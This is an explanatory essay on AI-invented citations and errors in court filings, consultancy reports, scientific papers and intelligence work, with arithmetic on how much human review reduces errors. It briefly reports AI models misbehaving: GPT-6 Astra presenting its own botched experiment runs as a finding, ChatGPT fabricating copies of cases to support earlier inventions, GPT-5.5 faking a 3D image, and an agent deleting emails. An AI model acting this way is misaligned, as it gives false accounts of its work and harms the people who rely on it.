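In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, complete with quotations. The opposing lawyers and the court challenged the decisions. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, the two lawyers stood by the decisions and then filed supposed copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge punished them for this as well as for the original mistake. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

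Charlotin includes cases where a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use remained unproven. His count was 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor. That is an increase of about five cases a day, although some of the additions may be older rulings that he found later.

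Many of the people involved are non-lawyers representing themselves. Penalties for lawyers vary, as these cases show. The second and third cases come from Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* and *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The fourth comes from AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and the last from Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

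| Case | What went wrong | Consequence for the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2023 | Six or more invented decisions, then fake copies of them | $5,000 fine and letters to the client and judges |
| Delaware | Invented authorities in a brief | $3,000 sanctions against two of three lawyers |
| Massachusetts | Fictitious citations and rulings in three filings | Removal from the case and up to $10,000 in costs |
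| US case, reported June 2026 | AI errors in a motion | $1,000 fine and a three-hour course |
| Firm with an AI policy | Invented quotations from real decisions | $2,500, paid by the lawyer personally |

The lawyer in the last row chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that the quotations did not exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the decisions. Because the decisions were real, this was a content failure that looking up the citations would not have exposed.

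In the Delaware case, the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. He was answerable for it because his name was on it, even though he had not had time to check it. He took responsibility for its errors, and the judge found that he had broken the conduct rules but did not fine him.

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI tool had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In another case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it to write a statement that would make a judge weep and bring the highest sentence.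 A search for invented citations would not have caught this problem. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but it left the four-year sentence in place.

Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who submit invented citations still win because they were right on the merits, although their credibility is badly damaged. The recommendation in the invented memo could likewise be right even if some of its sources didn't exist, but the minister would still have no way of knowing which parts to trust.

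### What courts require of lawyers

Courts and bar associations have mostly applied lawyers' existing duties to their use of AI. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI says lawyers must verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. In 2025 the High Court in London said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

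Newer rules are more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Checking that an authority exists takes seconds. How judges read "accurately cited" will determine whether the rule also covers citing a real decision that doesn't support the argument.

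The usual safeguard in court is the opposing side, which has a strong motive to look up every cited case. This safeguard weakens if both sides rely on a model. Amir's *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (June 2026) reported on a judge who removed lawyers from a case because both sides had used AI. A ministry's memo usually has no opposing side to check it.

### Error rates of legal research tools

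Legal publishers sell research tools that search a database of real decisions before they answer. In a 2025 article, Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers from leading tools, although the search should prevent invented cases. The UNC library also cites a 2026 appeals court case, *United States v. Farris*, as an example of the problem.

Magesh's team ran its tests in 2024, so those rates are weak evidence about the products' current versions. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still failed on about a third of their claims with web search. The similar rates don't prove that nothing has improved, because HalluHard counts single claims while Magesh's team counted whole answers, and the HalluHard models searched the open web instead of a legal database. AFP also notes that people most often used chatbots, not specialist tools, for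 the faulty filings. To learn the error rate of the product it pays for, a law firm would have to test that product on the firm's own questions.

### Government reports by consultants

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report had cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

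Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, which disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but the first version cited those references as support for the recommendations, and removing them does not show what else the recommendations were based on.

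A second case resembles the health ministry's memo even more closely. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte about C$1.6 million for a health workforce plan. In November 2025 a local news site found that the plan cited research papers that did not exist. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of citations and stood by the plan's conclusions.

In both cases an outsider found the errors after publication. Rudge needed to know the field to become suspicious, but anyone could have confirmed the suspicion by searching a library catalogue. The client could have asked for a copy or a link for every source before paying.

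### Invented references in science

Peer reviewers miss invented references too. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, announced that it had scanned more than 4,800 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found at least 100 invented citations in about 50 papers, around 1% of the total. Several reviewers had approved each paper. The conference's organisers replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Reviewers mostly judge methods and results and rarely look up every reference, so they can miss invented citations even when they read a paper carefully.

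The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not allow chatbots to be listed as authors, because they can't take responsibility for the work. Human authors must disclose how they used AI and answer for everything they submit, including the citations.

Systematic reviews, which collect all the trials on a question, have stricter procedures. Cochrane, the best-known publisher of such reviews in medicine, requires at least two people, working independently, to decide which studies to include and to extract the results. In 2025 Cochrane and three other organisations issued a joint position that allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't weaken the review's methods. Reviewers must report how they used it, and they remain responsible for the result.

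The rule about two people is valuable because it reduces the miss rate. If each person misses a share m of the errors, and they miss them independently, both miss

m × m.

If each person misses 20% of errors, both miss 4%, so an average of 0.4 of the memo's ten errors would remain, compared with two after a single check. If each misses 70%, both miss 49%, and about five errors would remain. This calculation requires both people to work from the trial reports. If they start from the same draft by the model, the figure of 4,100 participants may mislead both of them in the same way, and the second check then adds much less than the formula predicts.

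A model could replace one of the two people extracting simple data such as enrolment. The person and the model would work separately, and the person would reopen the report wherever their figures differ. This fits the spirit of the joint position, provided the reviewers have first tested the model on reports whose figures they already know.

### Standards for intelligence analysis

US intelligence agencies have written standards for a problem much like the memo's, in which a decision-maker relies on an analysis without seeing the evidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives, and separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. It also assigns numerical ranges to words for probability, so "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80%. A companion directive, 206, requires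 source references in finished reports.

These standards apply whatever tool an analyst uses, and they rule out some habits that using a model encourages. An analyst has to cite the document behind a model's reply, because the reply itself is not a source. The analyst also has to look at the evidence before choosing a word like "likely", because a model's "likely" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, and a summary made during compaction can turn a tentative finding into a firm one.

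The agencies' *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework* dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. Under it, they should keep people accountable for decisions and document a system's purpose and limits. This advice is sound, but it sets no error rate at which an analyst should stop relying on a model and no minimum amount of checking.

National agencies rarely publish their mistakes, so the best public example comes from a police force. In 2025 West Midlands Police in England assessed the risks of letting supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv attend a football match in Birmingham. The assessment mentioned an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place. Officials barred the supporters. The chief constable first told MPs that the error came from a Google search, then wrote to them in January 2026 that it had come from Copilot. He retired that month. The force broke a basic sourcing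 rule, because its own leader did not know where a claim in the assessment had come from.

### Which failures came from long chats

These cases are good evidence that people pass on a model's inventions without checking them, but weak evidence about long conversations. For example, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court in London, and the reference apparently came from an AI answer shown during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*. That error almost certainly did not involve a long chat.

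The New York lawyers in *Mata* went back to ChatGPT for copies of the decisions it had invented, and it invented the copies too. This is an example of a model adding new inventions to support old ones. But the length of the chat doesn't explain the first inventions, because they came before that request.

The public accounts of the Nigerian oil dispute, the two Deloitte reports, the NeurIPS papers and the police assessment don't give the length of the sessions. The same is true of a 2025 medical case, in which a 60-year-old man replaced his table salt with toxic sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. The doctors who treated him never saw the chat.

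In the two clearest real failures in long sessions, a weeks-long conversation convinced Allan Brooks that he had made discoveries that were in fact imaginary, and OpenClaw reportedly deleted emails after compaction. Neither case involved professional analysis, so the case for worrying about a memo written over 60 turns rests mainly on experiments. If organisations kept the transcript with each finished document, an investigator could trace an error back to the turn where it first appeared.

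### When the model is better than the doctor

In medicine, an expert's check may not improve the result. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The study used a test introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), with 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or the system starts with little information, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, which has the full case file, answers the questions.

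MAI-DxO gave the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

An earlier version of the study had reported 85.5% for the system and 20% for 21 physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues. In the new version, access to references raised the physicians' result by 14 points, but they remained 47 points behind the system. They still worked alone, whereas in practice such cases go to specialists or teams, who did not take part. The cases were also simulated, so the study can't show whether patients would do better.

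Another *Science* study, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, addresses part of that limitation. An AI model diagnosed patients better than doctors did in a real-world test, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

The Microsoft result also shows that a model can gather information over many steps and still do well. The system chose its own questions and got reliable answers, whereas the models in sharded conversations had to work with whatever the user revealed next. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *ThReadMed-QA*, however, GPT-5's answers to real patients got worse by the patients' third question.

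Suppose that a physician reviews the system's diagnoses. Let q be the system's accuracy, a the chance that the physician replaces a wrong diagnosis with the right one, and b the chance that the physician replaces a right diagnosis with a wrong one. The accuracy after review is

q + (1 − q)a − qb.

Review therefore helps only if a/b is greater than q/(1 − q). With q at 0.83, the physician has to be almost five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. The table gives some examples:

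| Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 86.4% |
| 30% | 10% | 79.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 83.2% |

A physician who always followed their own opinion would lower accuracy to 36%, so reviewers who simply redo the diagnosis and trust their own answer are likely to do harm on cases like these.

Physicians can do better by checking things that don't require them to diagnose better than the system. The test supplied correct facts about each case, but a real patient may forget to mention a medicine, and a laboratory may mix up two samples. A physician can examine the patient, confirm the facts the diagnosis depends on and order another test before a dangerous treatment. The patient's wishes also matter, and a correct diagnosis doesn't reveal them. Similarly, an expert checking the memo may judge the trials less well than the model but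 can still open the report and see that 1,400 people enrolled.

Under US law, software that advises physicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device only if the physicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Physicians can check a diagnosis when the software lists the findings behind it. Without that list, they can only accept the diagnosis or replace it.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. To measure the value of physician review, researchers would also need to record each change a physician makes after seeing the system's answer, and whether the change was right.

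### Real work at Epoch AI

Unlike a diagnosis, which has one expected answer, a memo has to meet many requirements at once. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 none of six recent models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work, which is a further reason not to let a model review its own memo.

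*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round in October that used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on a checklist, and that every one of these pieces would have needed revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Every number in such a report could be correct, so a reviewer would have to ask why so many runs had failed, which takes some knowledge of how such experiments go wrong.

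The result of "none" understates what the models can do. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it. If the researchers drop tasks once models can do them, only tasks that models fail will remain. In November, two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee.

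Grading by hand is expensive, but automatic grading is hard to trust for this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of a 3D image that GPT-5.5 faked. To detect the fake, a judge has to open the project in the right software and inspect the object's shape. AI judges are weak at using such software for the same reason that AI workers are.

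### What the rules have in common

The rules in law, science and intelligence all hold people responsible for the text, even if another person or an AI wrote it. Under most of them, someone is also expected to open the sources, and several require authors to disclose AI use. These rules aren't specific to long conversations, but opening the source works equally well for checking a figure the model invented in its first reply and one it copied from an earlier reply.

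There is little evidence of how well the rules work. The number of court cases has risen quickly although lawyers already had a duty to check, but this doesn't by itself show that the rules are failing. Calculating an error rate from Charlotin's count would require knowing how many filings people prepared with AI. If that number grew faster than the count, the rate fell. Courts may also have become better at noticing errors. The firm with the AI policy and 200 trained employees is a warning against relying on training, but it is only one firm, and firms whose checks worked don't appear in the database.

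Penalties probably help somewhat, as they did against wrong AI advice in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, but those participants were answering quiz-like questions, not signing court filings. A direct test would give professionals documents with planted errors, require some of them to sign for the result and others to record the passage that supports each claim, and count the errors each group missed. Recorded passages already have a practical advantage over a signature alone, like the local lawyer's in Delaware, because another person can open them and see whether the check took place.
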